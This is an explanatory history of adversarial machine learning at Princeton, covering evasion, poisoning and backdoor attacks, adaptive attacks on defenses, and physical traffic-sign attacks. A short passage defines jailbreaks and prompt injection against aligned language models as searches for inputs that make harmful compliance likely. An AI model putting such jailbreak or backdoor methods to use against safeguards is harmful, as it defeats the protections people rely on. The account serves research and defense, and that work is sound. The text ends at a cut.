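# Princeton's adversarial machine learning research before language models, and what it passed on to jailbreak research

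## The Princeton group and the attacks it studied

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems fail, and of how to build systems that resist such attempts. Its best-known finding is that a change too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. They had described the effect in neural networks by the end of 2013, and many papers on attacks and defenses followed. A group at Princeton University under Prateek Mittal, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, began contributing in about 2017. The group first worked on programs that classify images. From 2023, some of its members attacked language models with related methods and tested the safeguards that others had put on those models.

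Mittal came to the subject from network security and privacy. According to the Blavatnik Awards' *Prateek Mittal*, a profile for a science prize, he took his doctorate at the University of Illinois under Nikita Borisov and then worked with Dawn Song at Berkeley. Much of his reputation comes from his work on certificates, the digital documents that a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. He and his colleagues showed that an attacker who diverts internet traffic could obtain a certificate for someone else's site. They then worked with Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues certificates, on checking each applicant from several points on the network. According to the University of Illinois' *Prateek Mittal* (2024), his influence on Let's Encrypt has directly affected hundreds of millions of users.

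The group took up machine learning alongside this work. Princeton University's list of Mittal's grants includes one on de-anonymization from July 2016, one on internet censorship from August 2017 and one on adversarial learning from July 2018. His student Bhagoji had already begun research with him on the security of machine learning in February 2016, according to Bhagoji's curriculum vitae (Bhagoji, 2026).

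### One classifier, three points of attack

To build a program that reads traffic signs for a car, developers collect photographs and label each one correctly as "stop", "speed limit 50" and so on. They then choose a neural network, which is a formula that turns the brightness values of a picture into a probability for every label, using many adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on a given photograph, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a stop sign, the loss is about 0.01 if the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gives "stop" a probability of 0.01. In each of many small training steps, the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. When the loss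 is low enough, the developers freeze the weights and use the network on new signs.

An attacker can target a machine-learning program in three places, and Mittal's group worked on all of them, as Princeton University's *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks* explained in 2019. The most direct is the input. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and alters what the camera sees, for example by changing a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit. A few splotches of colour on a restaurant sign, which the car should ignore, can also make it brake. When Nathans interviewed Mittal and his students for *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us* in October 2020, Mittal called this threat much more surprising than tampering with the training data. An evasion attack can fool a network even when it has learned well from untampered data.

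Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data. A crude attacker mislabels photographs in bulk and makes the network worse at everything, which its makers will probably notice. Backdoor poisoning is harder to catch. The attacker adds a few hundred pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square, called the trigger, in one corner and labels them "speed limit". The network still learns what a stop sign looks like from the other photographs, but it also learns that a yellow square means a speed limit. It passes the makers' tests because none of their test pictures has the square, and it misreads a real stop sign when the attacker sticks a yellow square to it.

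The group also studied a version of poisoning that targets federated learning, in which participants don't share their photographs. Each participant's device trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a company combines into one shared network. A dishonest participant can send back changes that make the shared network misread a chosen sign. Bhagoji and his coauthors named this attack model poisoning.

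The remaining target is the training data. Suppose that the photographs came from drivers whose insurer had fitted a camera to the car after an accident. In membership inference, an attacker who has a picture from one driver's camera tries to find out whether it was in the training set, which would reveal something about that driver. The attack works because networks tend to fit the examples they trained on more closely than new ones. The simplest method is to run the network on the picture and guess "member" if the loss falls below some threshold. When half of the candidate pictures are members, random guessing is right half the time, so the attack's accuracy above one half measures how much the network leaks about membership. Liwei Song, the student who led this part of the work, described to Nathans the more serious case of a model trained on a hospital's records, where membership means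 that the person was a patient. He distinguished security attacks, which aim to cause a wrong prediction, from privacy attacks, which aim to obtain information about the training data.

In the same interview, Mittal knew of no real accident that an adversary had caused by fooling a car, and Song knew of no concrete privacy attack on a model in real use. But spammers were already trying to get past filters that rely on machine learning.

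### What the attacker knows

Calling a classifier secure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the traffic signs, the attacker might want the car to miss a stop sign, have a copy of the network's weights, and be able to put stickers on the sign but not touch the camera. Another threat model might let the attacker change every pixel of the picture, but only slightly. A network can withstand the second attacker and fail against the first, so a robustness figure is meaningful only for a specific threat model.

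What matters most is how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients exactly. One with black-box access can only submit pictures and see the answers, like a customer of an online service. Bhagoji's *Research Statement* explains that this is enough to mount an attack, because the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker raises one brightness value slightly and notes the loss, lowers it slightly and notes the loss again, then divides the difference by the distance between the two settings. Repeating this for all 3,072 brightness values in a colour picture 32 pixels square takes 6,144 queries for one gradient. Bhagoji reduced that number by dimensionality reduction, which means working with far fewer quantities than there are brightness values.

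An attacker can also fool a black-box model with very few queries. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar pictures, uses white-box access to the substitute to make adversarial examples for it, and submits those examples to the target. Success depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example to fool models other than the one it was made for.

The car's makers might defend against such attacks by blurring every picture before the network reads it. If an attacker ignores the blur, it will remove much of the fine detail the attack depends on, and the defense will look strong. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defense works and designs the attack against it. Here the attacker computes the gradient through the blur and the network together to find changes that survive blurring. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know the system,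 and researchers studying adversarial examples adopted the same assumption after many defenses had failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

### The evasion problem, its solver and the defense built on it

Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, θ for the weights and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. The evasion attacker looks for a change δ to the picture:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

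The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size the threat model permits. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single brightness value, and a common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t) instead.

Close to x, the loss is nearly linear, with one slope for each brightness value. The attacker's best move under this limit is therefore to change every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which increases it by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Each term in that sum may be tiny, but there are 150,528 of them for a color picture 224 pixels square. This is one common explanation of why changes too small to see can be enough to fool a classifier.

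The linear picture fails further out, so attackers take many short steps. Projected gradient descent, the usual solver, starts from x or from a random point near it and repeats

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign ∇L(θ, x′, y) )

The gradient ∇L is taken here with respect to the picture's brightness values, rather than the weights as in training. The sign keeps only the direction of change for each value, up or down, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value that has passed the limit back to the nearest permitted one. (The procedure is called "descent" even though the attacker is raising the loss, because raising the loss is equivalent to lowering its negative.) With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a brightness value that starts at 100 and whose gradient is always positive rises to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, where it stays because the projection cancels every later step.

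This search is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the limit, so if it fails, another attack might still succeed. Certified robustness is a much stronger claim and much harder to get, because it requires a proof that no attack within the threat model can change the network's answer on a given picture.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. Bhagoji credits the method to Madry and colleagues, who posed it as a problem with two layers:

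minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer part is ordinary training. For each batch of photographs, the computer runs projected gradient descent against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered pictures and their true labels. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. The resulting network resists the kind of change it was trained on, but it usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures and may have no protection against other kinds of change. Song's research also raised the concern that such training could expose the training data to membership inference.

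### Who did the work, and where they went

Bhagoji was a doctoral student from 2015 to 2020 and contributed to most of the early projects. He worked on defenses that transform the data, on model poisoning and on mathematical limits to robustness. He lists Sitawarin, Song, Sehwag, Xiang and Panda among the students he mentored at Princeton. After some years at the University of Chicago, he became an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in February 2025.

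Chawin Sitawarin led the traffic-sign papers with him while still an undergraduate. Sitawarin then earned a doctorate at Berkeley under David Wagner, held a postdoctoral post at Meta, and joined Google DeepMind in 2025. His recent research is on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read.

Song studied membership inference, as in his talk *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*. Vikash Sehwag worked on robust training and on inputs unlike anything in the training data. By 2023 his interests had moved to generative AI. The dblp bibliography lists his Princeton thesis as *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative AI*, and he went on to Sony AI. Chong Xiang built certified defenses against adversarial patches, small regions of an image where the attacker can set each pixel to any value. He finished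 his doctorate in 2024 and joined NVIDIA's security and privacy research team the next year.

Ashwinee Panda and Saeed Mahloujifar worked with Bhagoji on a defense against model poisoning. Mahloujifar also worked on backdoors with Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie, and in 2025 he and Sitawarin co-authored a preprint on how much language models memorize. Qi came to Princeton after a degree at Zhejiang University in 2021, and Mittal and Peter Henderson advised him. He says his research started with adversarial examples and backdoors, then expanded into the alignment of language models. A grant from OpenAI supported part of it, according to *Xiangyu Qi*, a profile at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He now works at OpenAI on making language models robust, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

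Sitawarin, Bhagoji, Arsalan Mosenia, Mung Chiang and Mittal wrote the traffic-sign papers. Of the five, only Mittal also co-wrote the group's later papers on jailbreaking models with images and on undoing their safety training. Qi, Xie and Panda came to those papers from research on backdoors and poisoning. Anything the group's later projects took from the first ones had to come through Mittal and coauthors who overlapped for a few years, or through published papers, which anyone could read.

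### Aligned language models and jailbreaks

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its makers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on human judgments about which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones, such as a request for help making a poison. Researchers in this field call such a model aligned. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model itself, that makes the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. When the jailbreak is an input, the attacker's problem closely resembles the one with the stop sign. The attacker keeps the harmful request fixed and searches for extra text or an accompanying picture that makes a compliant reply as probable as possible. Projected gradient descent works almost unchanged on pictures. Text is harder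 to search because words are separate units, and a small step along a gradient usually lands between them. An attacker who can alter the weights may instead train the model to stop refusing. For both classifiers and language models, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. The rate is less certain for language models because, while a traffic sign has one correct label, somebody has to judge whether a model's reply would really help a person make the poison.

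## 2017: A defense by dimensionality reduction and the attack that broke it

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed protecting a classifier by discarding most of the information in each input before classifying it. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal wrote the first version, from April 2017. Sitawarin helped with the experiments and became an author when they revised it. The results below come from the April version because other researchers re-tested it within weeks.

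### Keeping only the leading components

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture is 28 pixels square, with 784 brightness values, but these values don't vary independently. Neighbouring pixels tend to be dark together, and pixels at the border are almost always blank. Principal component analysis is a statistical method that takes advantage of this. It describes each picture by weighted combinations of its pixels, called components, and ranks the components by how much the training pictures vary along them.

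The defense works as follows:

1. Average the training pictures and subtract the average from each one.
2. Calculate how each pair of pixels varies together across the training set. The eigenvectors of the resulting 784-by-784 matrix are the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the pictures along uᵢ.
3. Keep the k components with the largest variance, as the columns of a matrix Uₖ.
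4. Replace each training picture x with the k numbers Uₖᵀx and train a new classifier on them.
5. Apply the same projection to every new picture before classifying it.

On MNIST, 331 components are enough to keep 99% of the variance. The authors tried values of k as low as 10.

In the revised version, they raised the obvious objection that a neural network could learn this projection without help, since its first layer is already a linear function of the input. They answered that ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a projection that makes the network harder to fool, even when one is available.

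They worked out why the projection should help for a linear classifier, which computes a score g(x) = w·x + b and uses its sign to choose between two labels. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has Euclidean length |g(x)|/‖w‖ and points along w, so for a given score, larger weights let an attacker succeed with a smaller change. Low-variance components tend to get the large weights, because for two components to influence the score equally, each needs a weight proportional to 1/√λᵢ, where λᵢ is its variance. Suppose the training pictures typically vary by 5 units along a broad component and by 0.1 along a narrow one. For each to move the score by 1, the broad component needs a weight of 0.2 and the narrow one a weight of 10. An attacker who shifts the picture by 0.1 then moves the score by 0.02 along the broad component, but by 1 along the narrow one. Dropping the narrow component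 loses a little information but removes the direction in which a small shift changes the score most.

The authors plotted the weights of a classifier trained on MNIST and found this pattern in every component except the first, which had both the largest variance and the largest weight. They gave no comparable derivation for neural networks.

### The gains, and the attackers behind them

Bhagoji and his coauthors tested the defense against two attackers. The "vanilla" attacker prepares adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and submits them to the defended one. The "strategic" attacker knows about the projection and attacks the defended classifier directly, making this an adaptive attack. They measured the size of a change to an image by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

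The defense appeared to work very well against vanilla attacks. Without the defense, changes of size 1.0 caused a linear support vector machine, which picks the digit with the highest linear score, to misclassify 99.97% of the pictures it had previously got right. With the defense set to 50 components, the figure fell to 1.85%.

The strategic attacker did much better. At size 0.5, the error rate fell from 99% without the defense to about 20% with 70 components. At size 1.3, where the changes become clearly visible, it fell only from 100% to 77%. The paper's preferred measure was the size of the change needed to fool the classifier on half of the pictures. With 50 components, this rose almost sixfold, from 0.16 to 0.95, while accuracy on untampered digits fell from 91.5% to 90.3%. These results are hard to dispute because a formula gives the smallest change that fools a linear classifier,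 so no attacker could have done better.

The defense helped a neural network less, and the evidence was weaker. The network was small and fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. With 30 components, strategic changes of size 1.44 caused errors 43% of the time instead of 92%, but changes of size 2.05 still caused errors 82% of the time, compared with 98% without the defense. To reach 90% errors, the attacker needed a change of 2.45 instead of 1.43. When the attack instead limited the largest change to any single pixel, the defense with 50 components raised the size needed for 90% errors only from 0.12 to 0.15.

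Both attacks on the network computed the gradient once and took a single step. The evaluation therefore assumed an attacker who knew everything about the defense but barely searched for inputs that would fool the network. A network that resists one large step can still be easy to fool with many small ones.

The authors also tested the defense on data from a phone's motion sensors, which a support vector machine sorted into six activities such as walking and sitting. Keeping only 30 of the 561 components roughly doubled the change an attacker needed to reach a 90% error rate, from 0.65 to 1.26, but it lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 91.1%.

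They acknowledged that the defense brought little or no improvement on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and are the usual choice for images. They suspected that such networks already make good use of the structure of images, so the projection adds nothing. They recommended combining their method with others, such as adversarial training.

### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

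In May 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley examined ten defenses from seven recent papers. Their collection was mainly of methods for detecting adversarial examples, though the Princeton method tries to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, considered an attacker unaware of the defense, one who knows it completely, and one who knows how it works but lacks its trained parameters and exact training data. They used an attack of their own that looks for the smallest change producing a chosen wrong label t:

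minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( [largest Zᵢ(x′) among labels i ≠ t] − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The term ℓ falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once t's score is higher by κ, so a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attacker finds it by binary search. The attack uses raw scores because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, and no single value of c would work well with them throughout. It takes many steps of gradient descent, whereas the Princeton attacks on neural networks had taken one.

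Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the Princeton defense on MNIST with the same kind of fully connected network. They trained 26 models that kept between 9 and 784 components, and attacked each with full knowledge of the defense. The model that kept 25 components was the hardest to fool. On average, fooling it took a change to the image nearly three times as large as fooling the model that kept all 784. This confirmed that the projection makes a fully connected network more robust.

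They then compared the defense with an ordinary convolutional network that had none. Almost any such network took larger changes to fool than the best defended model, and one reached 99.5% accuracy, against about 97% for the defended models. To rule out the network's design as the explanation, they tested a variant of the defense that projects the picture onto the leading components and maps the result back to pixels, so that a convolutional network can read it. The network with this defense was no more robust than the plain one. They wrote that the Princeton researchers had presented this variant without using it, although the Princeton paper reports a disappointing experiment with it on a convolutional network.

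The two papers' measurements agree more than the verdict "not secure" suggests. Both show an improvement on fully connected networks and essentially none on convolutional ones. The sizes of the improvements aren't directly comparable, because the Princeton attacker accepted any wrong label and Carlini and Wagner's had to reach a chosen one. The researchers disagreed about the baseline. Bhagoji and his coauthors considered a method useful if it strengthened several kinds of classifier, even if it failed on one. Carlini and Wagner thought a defense was pointless if its user could get better accuracy and robustness by choosing a standard network, and on images they were right. They did not test support vector machines or motion-sensor data, so the gains there still stand, though it's unclear how useful a more robust linear classifier is.

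Of the ten defenses, five did not increase robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. One defense blurred each picture first. Carlini and Wagner got past it by attacking the blur and the network together, and needed no larger changes than they did without the blur. Another trained the network to recognise adversarial examples as an eleventh class alongside the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

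The method that was hardest to defeat ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and flagged a picture if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed and made the defense look far stronger than it was, because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then summed the attacker's loss over many fixed random settings, and this new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it needed changes about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see them.

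They advised anyone proposing a defense to test it with a strong iterative attack and to show that it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. They suggested building such an attack by minimizing a differentiable function that is lowest when the image both fools the classifier and escapes detection. They also asked for results on more than MNIST, for false-alarm rates alongside detection rates, and for public code. They wrote that most of the papers they had examined followed none of this advice.

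### How adaptive testing became the norm

New defenses kept failing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018, and circumvented seven. They found that those seven made gradients useless to a standard attack without removing the adversarial examples, so the attack failed and the network seemed robust.

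The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. A defense may shatter gradients by including an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding each brightness value to one of a few levels. It may randomize the network or the input, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it may feed the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. An attacker can get around rounding by keeping the operation but using a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. To get around randomness, the attacker can average over many random draws, much as in the attack on the random-units detector. For a long chain of computations, a change of variables may let the attacker avoid differentiating through the chain. Athalye and his coauthors urged researchers to check for obfuscated gradients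 before treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

By 2020, researchers generally agreed that they should test defenses against adaptive attacks, but they often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defenses from three major conferences and circumvented all of them, although the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so the paper recommends designing an attack by hand for each defense and continuing to tune it, since running a fixed set of attacks proves little. To teach the method, the paper describes how the team developed each attack.

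According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), researchers were quickly adopting this convention. The survey also warns about certified defenses, which people sometimes assume are safe from adaptive attacks. Ghiasi and colleagues had defeated some of them with changes that exceeded the certified size limit but were still hard to see, and that produced false certificates. The proofs held only for the threat model they covered. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines of Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of weak defenses that attract attention.

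### Where the Princeton group's habit came from

Mittal's group had already considered strategic attackers, who know about the defense, in its April 2017 paper, a month before Carlini and Wagner's re-test. In that paper, Bhagoji and colleagues complained that earlier defenses might protect only against existing attacks. Their example was distillation, a way of retraining a network that had seemed to resist attack until Carlini and Wagner modified their attack. The group had therefore taken at least part of the principle from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work, not from the re-test. Carlini and Wagner credited their three kinds of attacker to a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

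In April, the group lacked a strong enough attack on neural networks. The revised version added Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, which the group called the best known, and claimed that the defense doubled the resources needed by an attacker who knew about it. The group may have added the attack in response to the re-test. But the revision doesn't cite the re-test, even though it cites other work from as late as June 2017, and the attack was already public.

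Ideas also passed between the two groups when Sitawarin later took his doctorate under Wagner, one of the two people who had broken his defense. At Princeton, adaptive attacks became central to the group's work on backdoor defenses in 2022 and on language-model safeguards from 2024. But by then any group publishing on defenses was under pressure to use such attacks, so Princeton's later use of them doesn't show that this early failure had a lasting effect.

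In his own account of his research, Bhagoji still lists the data-transformation defense among his contributions and doesn't mention the re-test. He says that his later mathematical limits on robustness "step away from an attack-defense arms race", because they describe the best that any classifier could do against the strongest possible attacker. He doesn't say whether the defense's failure in the re-test made him want to change direction.

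## 2018: Traffic signs that fool classifiers in the physical world

In the 2017 experiments, the attacker edited an image file and gave it straight to the classifier. Someone who wants to fool a passing car can only change an object beside the road, and the change must still fool the classifier when the car's camera photographs it. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues worked out how to print such signs in *DARTS* (2018), short for "deceiving autonomous cars with toxic signs". An extended abstract by the same five people, *Rogue Signs* (2018), describes part of the work and gives slightly different results.

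### From video frame to label

The researchers used standard parts to build the sign recognition system they attacked. It smooths each video frame, keeps only the edges and looks for circles with a Hough transform, which counts the edge points that fit each possible circle. It then crops a square around each circle from the original frame, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a convolutional network. The network was trained to recognize 43 kinds of sign using a German benchmark of 51,839 pictures, and labelled 98.5% of held-out pictures correctly. If its confidence in the top label falls below a threshold, the system treats the circle as a false alarm.

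The program needs the threshold because its detector accepts anything round. When the researchers randomly tilted and relit ordinary logos, 100 times each, the network's average confidence was low and its top label kept changing. The network labeled real traffic signs correctly almost every time, with confidence close to 1.

Ordinary adversarial examples work poorly on physical signs because they depend on many small changes in brightness surviving roughly intact. Printing loses the faintest changes, daylight shifts all the brightness values, the camera sees the sign at an angle, and shrinking the crop blends neighbouring pixels. The researchers simulated this damage on 1,000 benchmark pictures. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the chosen wrong label for 97.91% of them before random changes of angle, brightness and size, but for only 46.74% afterwards, even though the researchers had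 already adjusted the attack's settings to make it more robust. In the extended abstract, which mentions no such adjustment, the random changes undid about 90% of the attack's successes.

### Optimizing for many views at once

The remedy came from Athalye and colleagues, who called it expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for one change that works on average over many random views of the object. In *DARTS* the problem is

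minimize over δ: c · [ average over i = 1, …, B of ℓ( τᵢ(x + M·δ) ) ] + max( ‖δ‖, L )

Here x is the starting picture, shrunk to the network's input size, and δ is the change. The mask M is 1 on the sign and 0 on the background, which limits the change to the sign because the background will be different on the road. The function ℓ comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and κ again sets the desired confidence of the wrong classification.

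Each τᵢ is a random view made in three steps. The computer moves the picture's four corners to imitate a camera angle, adds a constant to every brightness value to imitate different lighting, and resizes the picture to imitate distance. All three steps are differentiable at least almost everywhere, so the gradient passes back through them to δ. A change that works from straight ahead but fails from the side scores poorly on the average, so the solver moves away from it.

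The last term keeps the change hard to see. The researchers measured ‖δ‖ as the sum of the absolute changes to the brightness values. Below the floor L, shrinking the change further no longer lowers the term, because a very faint change would be lost in printing. The constant c again balances success against visibility. The researchers usually set c = 3, κ = 100, L = 30 and B = 128. A run took 3,000 steps, or about a minute per sign. They then enlarged δ, added it to the full-size picture and printed the result.

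On the same 1,000 benchmark pictures, this attack succeeded on 99.07% before the random changes and 95.50% after them. On a harder set of high-resolution signs, the usual settings gave a success rate of 36.65% under simulated conditions. Removing random angles and brightness from the optimization reduced that rate to 6.26%. Removing only the brightness changes lowered it by about two percentage points, so nearly all the benefit came from the angles. Doubling κ raised the success rate from 36.65% to 50.91%, but made the change to the picture about a third larger.

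### Real signs, logos and blank discs

The simplest attack alters a picture of a real traffic sign. *DARTS* calls this an in-distribution attack because the network learned from pictures of this kind. *DARTS* started with 22 high-resolution pictures of signs and altered each one toward 20 randomly chosen target labels. When tested as digital files, the altered pictures received the target label 54.34% of the time.

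Their out-of-distribution attacks start from an image that isn't a traffic sign, such as a coffee shop's logo. The network assigns every image one of 43 labels, so an attacker can alter the logo until the network classifies it as a stop sign with high confidence. Seven logos with 20 target labels each gave 140 examples, which succeeded 85.71% of the time as digital images and 65.07% of the time under simulated conditions.

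A second version starts from a plain orange, white or blue disc. The attacker picks a shape, such as a heart or the words "Hello, World!", and the solver fills it with colors that make the classifier output the target label. A mask confines the changes to the shape, but nothing limits how strong the colors can be. When tested as digital images, these signs fooled the classifier less often than the logos did.

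For the road test, the researchers chose two signs of each kind that had done well in simulation, printed them as 30-inch posters and fixed them to a pole. They drove toward each poster three times from about 25 metres away, at about 16 kilometres an hour, with a camera behind the windshield. The program classified every fifth frame, which allows at most about 34 classifications per approach. The attack success rate is the percentage of frames the program gave the target label, out of those in which it detected the sign.

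| Starting picture | Drive-by, network the attacker knew | Drive-by, second network | File, second network | File, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic sign | 92.82% | 96.68% | 7.14% | 2.53% |
| Logo | 52.50% | 32.73% | 14.28% | 11.42% |
| Blank disc | 96.51% | 97.71% | 3.33% | 6.67% |

The authors claim real-world success rates above 90% for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution attacks. The discs and altered signs reached that rate, but the logos succeeded only about half the time. The authors suspected that their logo had a harder target label, and noted that the altered signs only had to make the classifier mistake one speed limit for another. Because they had picked the posters for their performance in simulation, the drive-by figures show what a careful attacker can achieve with a good sign, but little about how an average one would perform.

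### Prints that show two pictures

The third attack in *DARTS* uses a lenticular print, a ribbed plastic sheet that shows different pictures from different angles, instead of an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker cuts two pictures into thin strips, interlaces them and lays a sheet of narrow lenses on top, with each strip half as wide as a lens. A driver might see a speed limit while the car's camera, mounted at a different height, captures a "no passing" sign. Adversarial training doesn't help because the classifier correctly identifies the sign in the camera's image.

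The researchers calculated that the driver's and the camera's lines of sight must differ by between a quarter and a half of the lens's full viewing angle, or 12.5 to 25 degrees for the common lenses they used. They stuck three prints to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres away, at three heights. All three signs changed between the top and middle positions, which were 17 degrees apart, but none changed between the middle and bottom positions, which were 8 degrees apart. The program classified each sign as the picture visible from that height.

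They did not test these prints on the road, and the geometry is unfavorable. If the sign hangs level with the driver's eyes, as they suggest, and the camera sits half a metre lower, the two lines of sight are 12.5 degrees apart only when the car is about 2.3 metres from the sign. For the same angle at 25 metres, the camera would have to be more than 5 metres below the driver's eyes.

### Attacks without the weights

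To test transfer, Sitawarin and his coauthors gave the signs made for the first network to a second one with a different design. The drive-by results aren't directly comparable with the earlier, weaker ones, because they come from the better sign of each pair, while the earlier figures average both. When all the signs were tested as image files, only 3% to 14% transferred, and an attacker who can't query the target can't be sure which ones will. The researchers wrote that such attacks require no knowledge of the system, but both networks were trained on the same pictures, so their attacker effectively had the training data.

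An attacker who can query the target doesn't need to rely on transfer. Bhagoji had been working on this case with Warren He, Bo Li and Dawn Song, without Mittal. They estimated gradients through finite differences, which takes many queries on large pictures. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) puts the number of queries for one full gradient at 536,406 for a color picture 299 pixels square. Bhagoji's group needed far fewer, and attacked a content-moderation model sold by Clarifai, an image-recognition company.

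Bhagoji's description of this as the first demonstration that adversarial examples affect deployed systems is too broad. Liu, Chen and colleagues had already used transferred adversarial examples to fool Clarifai's general image labeling in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). In the same month as Bhagoji's preprint, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge reported in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that they had attacked Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognition using only the final answers. Later researchers found more efficient ways to estimate gradients. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), methods that avoid gradients altogether tend to work better when the threat model fixes the size of the change.

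*DARTS* cites the query attacks as one reason to take white-box results seriously, since query attacks can be nearly as powerful as white-box ones. An attacker could also rent a car of the same model as the target, show it many signs and train a copy of its classifier.

### Logos against adversarial training

The researchers retrained their network with a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary pictures and adversarial versions of them. They made the adversarial versions in a single gradient step, changing each brightness value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own attack took a minute per example, which was far too slow for training.

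Adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks using altered traffic signs from 54.34% to 2.53%, and of attacks using logos from 85.71% to 11.42%. Logo attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often as sign attacks before the defense, and about 4.5 times as often after it. The defense likely helped less against logos because adversarial training corrects the network only around its training pictures, which were all traffic signs. It does little to control the output for pictures that resemble a logo.

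The evidence is thin, though. The result depends on about 16 logos that still worked and roughly ten altered signs. The researchers didn't add altered logos to the training data, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also tried the multi-step training of Madry and colleagues, which failed to converge on their enlarged training set. It converged on the smaller original set, but the resulting network resisted attacks less well than the one trained with the single-step version. A network with more capacity might have done better. Even the weaker defense stopped almost nine in ten logo attacks.

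### The stop sign with stickers

Another team, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), showed in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that a few black and white stickers could make a classifier read a real stop sign as "speed limit 45". *DARTS* calls an early version of that paper concurrent work. Eykholt and Evtimov's team included Li and Dawn Song, Bhagoji's coauthors on the query attack.

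Both groups averaged the attacker's loss over many views. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles as well as synthetic changes, because they thought synthetic changes alone would miss some physical effects. Sitawarin and his coauthors needed only one picture. Eykholt's group also penalized colors a printer can't reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places, then ran it again on only those places.

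Eykholt and colleagues' stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of frames sampled from a moving car. Stickers made for a second classifier succeeded in 87.5% of frames. But the team cropped each frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped stationary photographs more loosely, the success rates averaged 70% and 60%. Princeton's *DARTS* used an automatic detector, added tests of transfer and adversarial training, and extended the attack to objects that aren't traffic signs. Eykholt and colleagues' altered sign was more realistic, since they put stickers on an existing sign, while the Princeton posters replaced the whole face.

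Other researchers doubted that either kind of result would matter to a car. A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and Lu and colleagues argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers failed against neural networks that do both. The Eykholt team soon adapted its method to these detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the back-and-forth between claims that physical attacks would fail and demonstrations that they worked. The Princeton team left neural-network detectors to future work, and its own detector was an easy target because it searched for circles rather than for the features of a traffic sign. The team also left open whether a car's other sensors might contradict a false sign.

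### Realistic pictures and commercial cars

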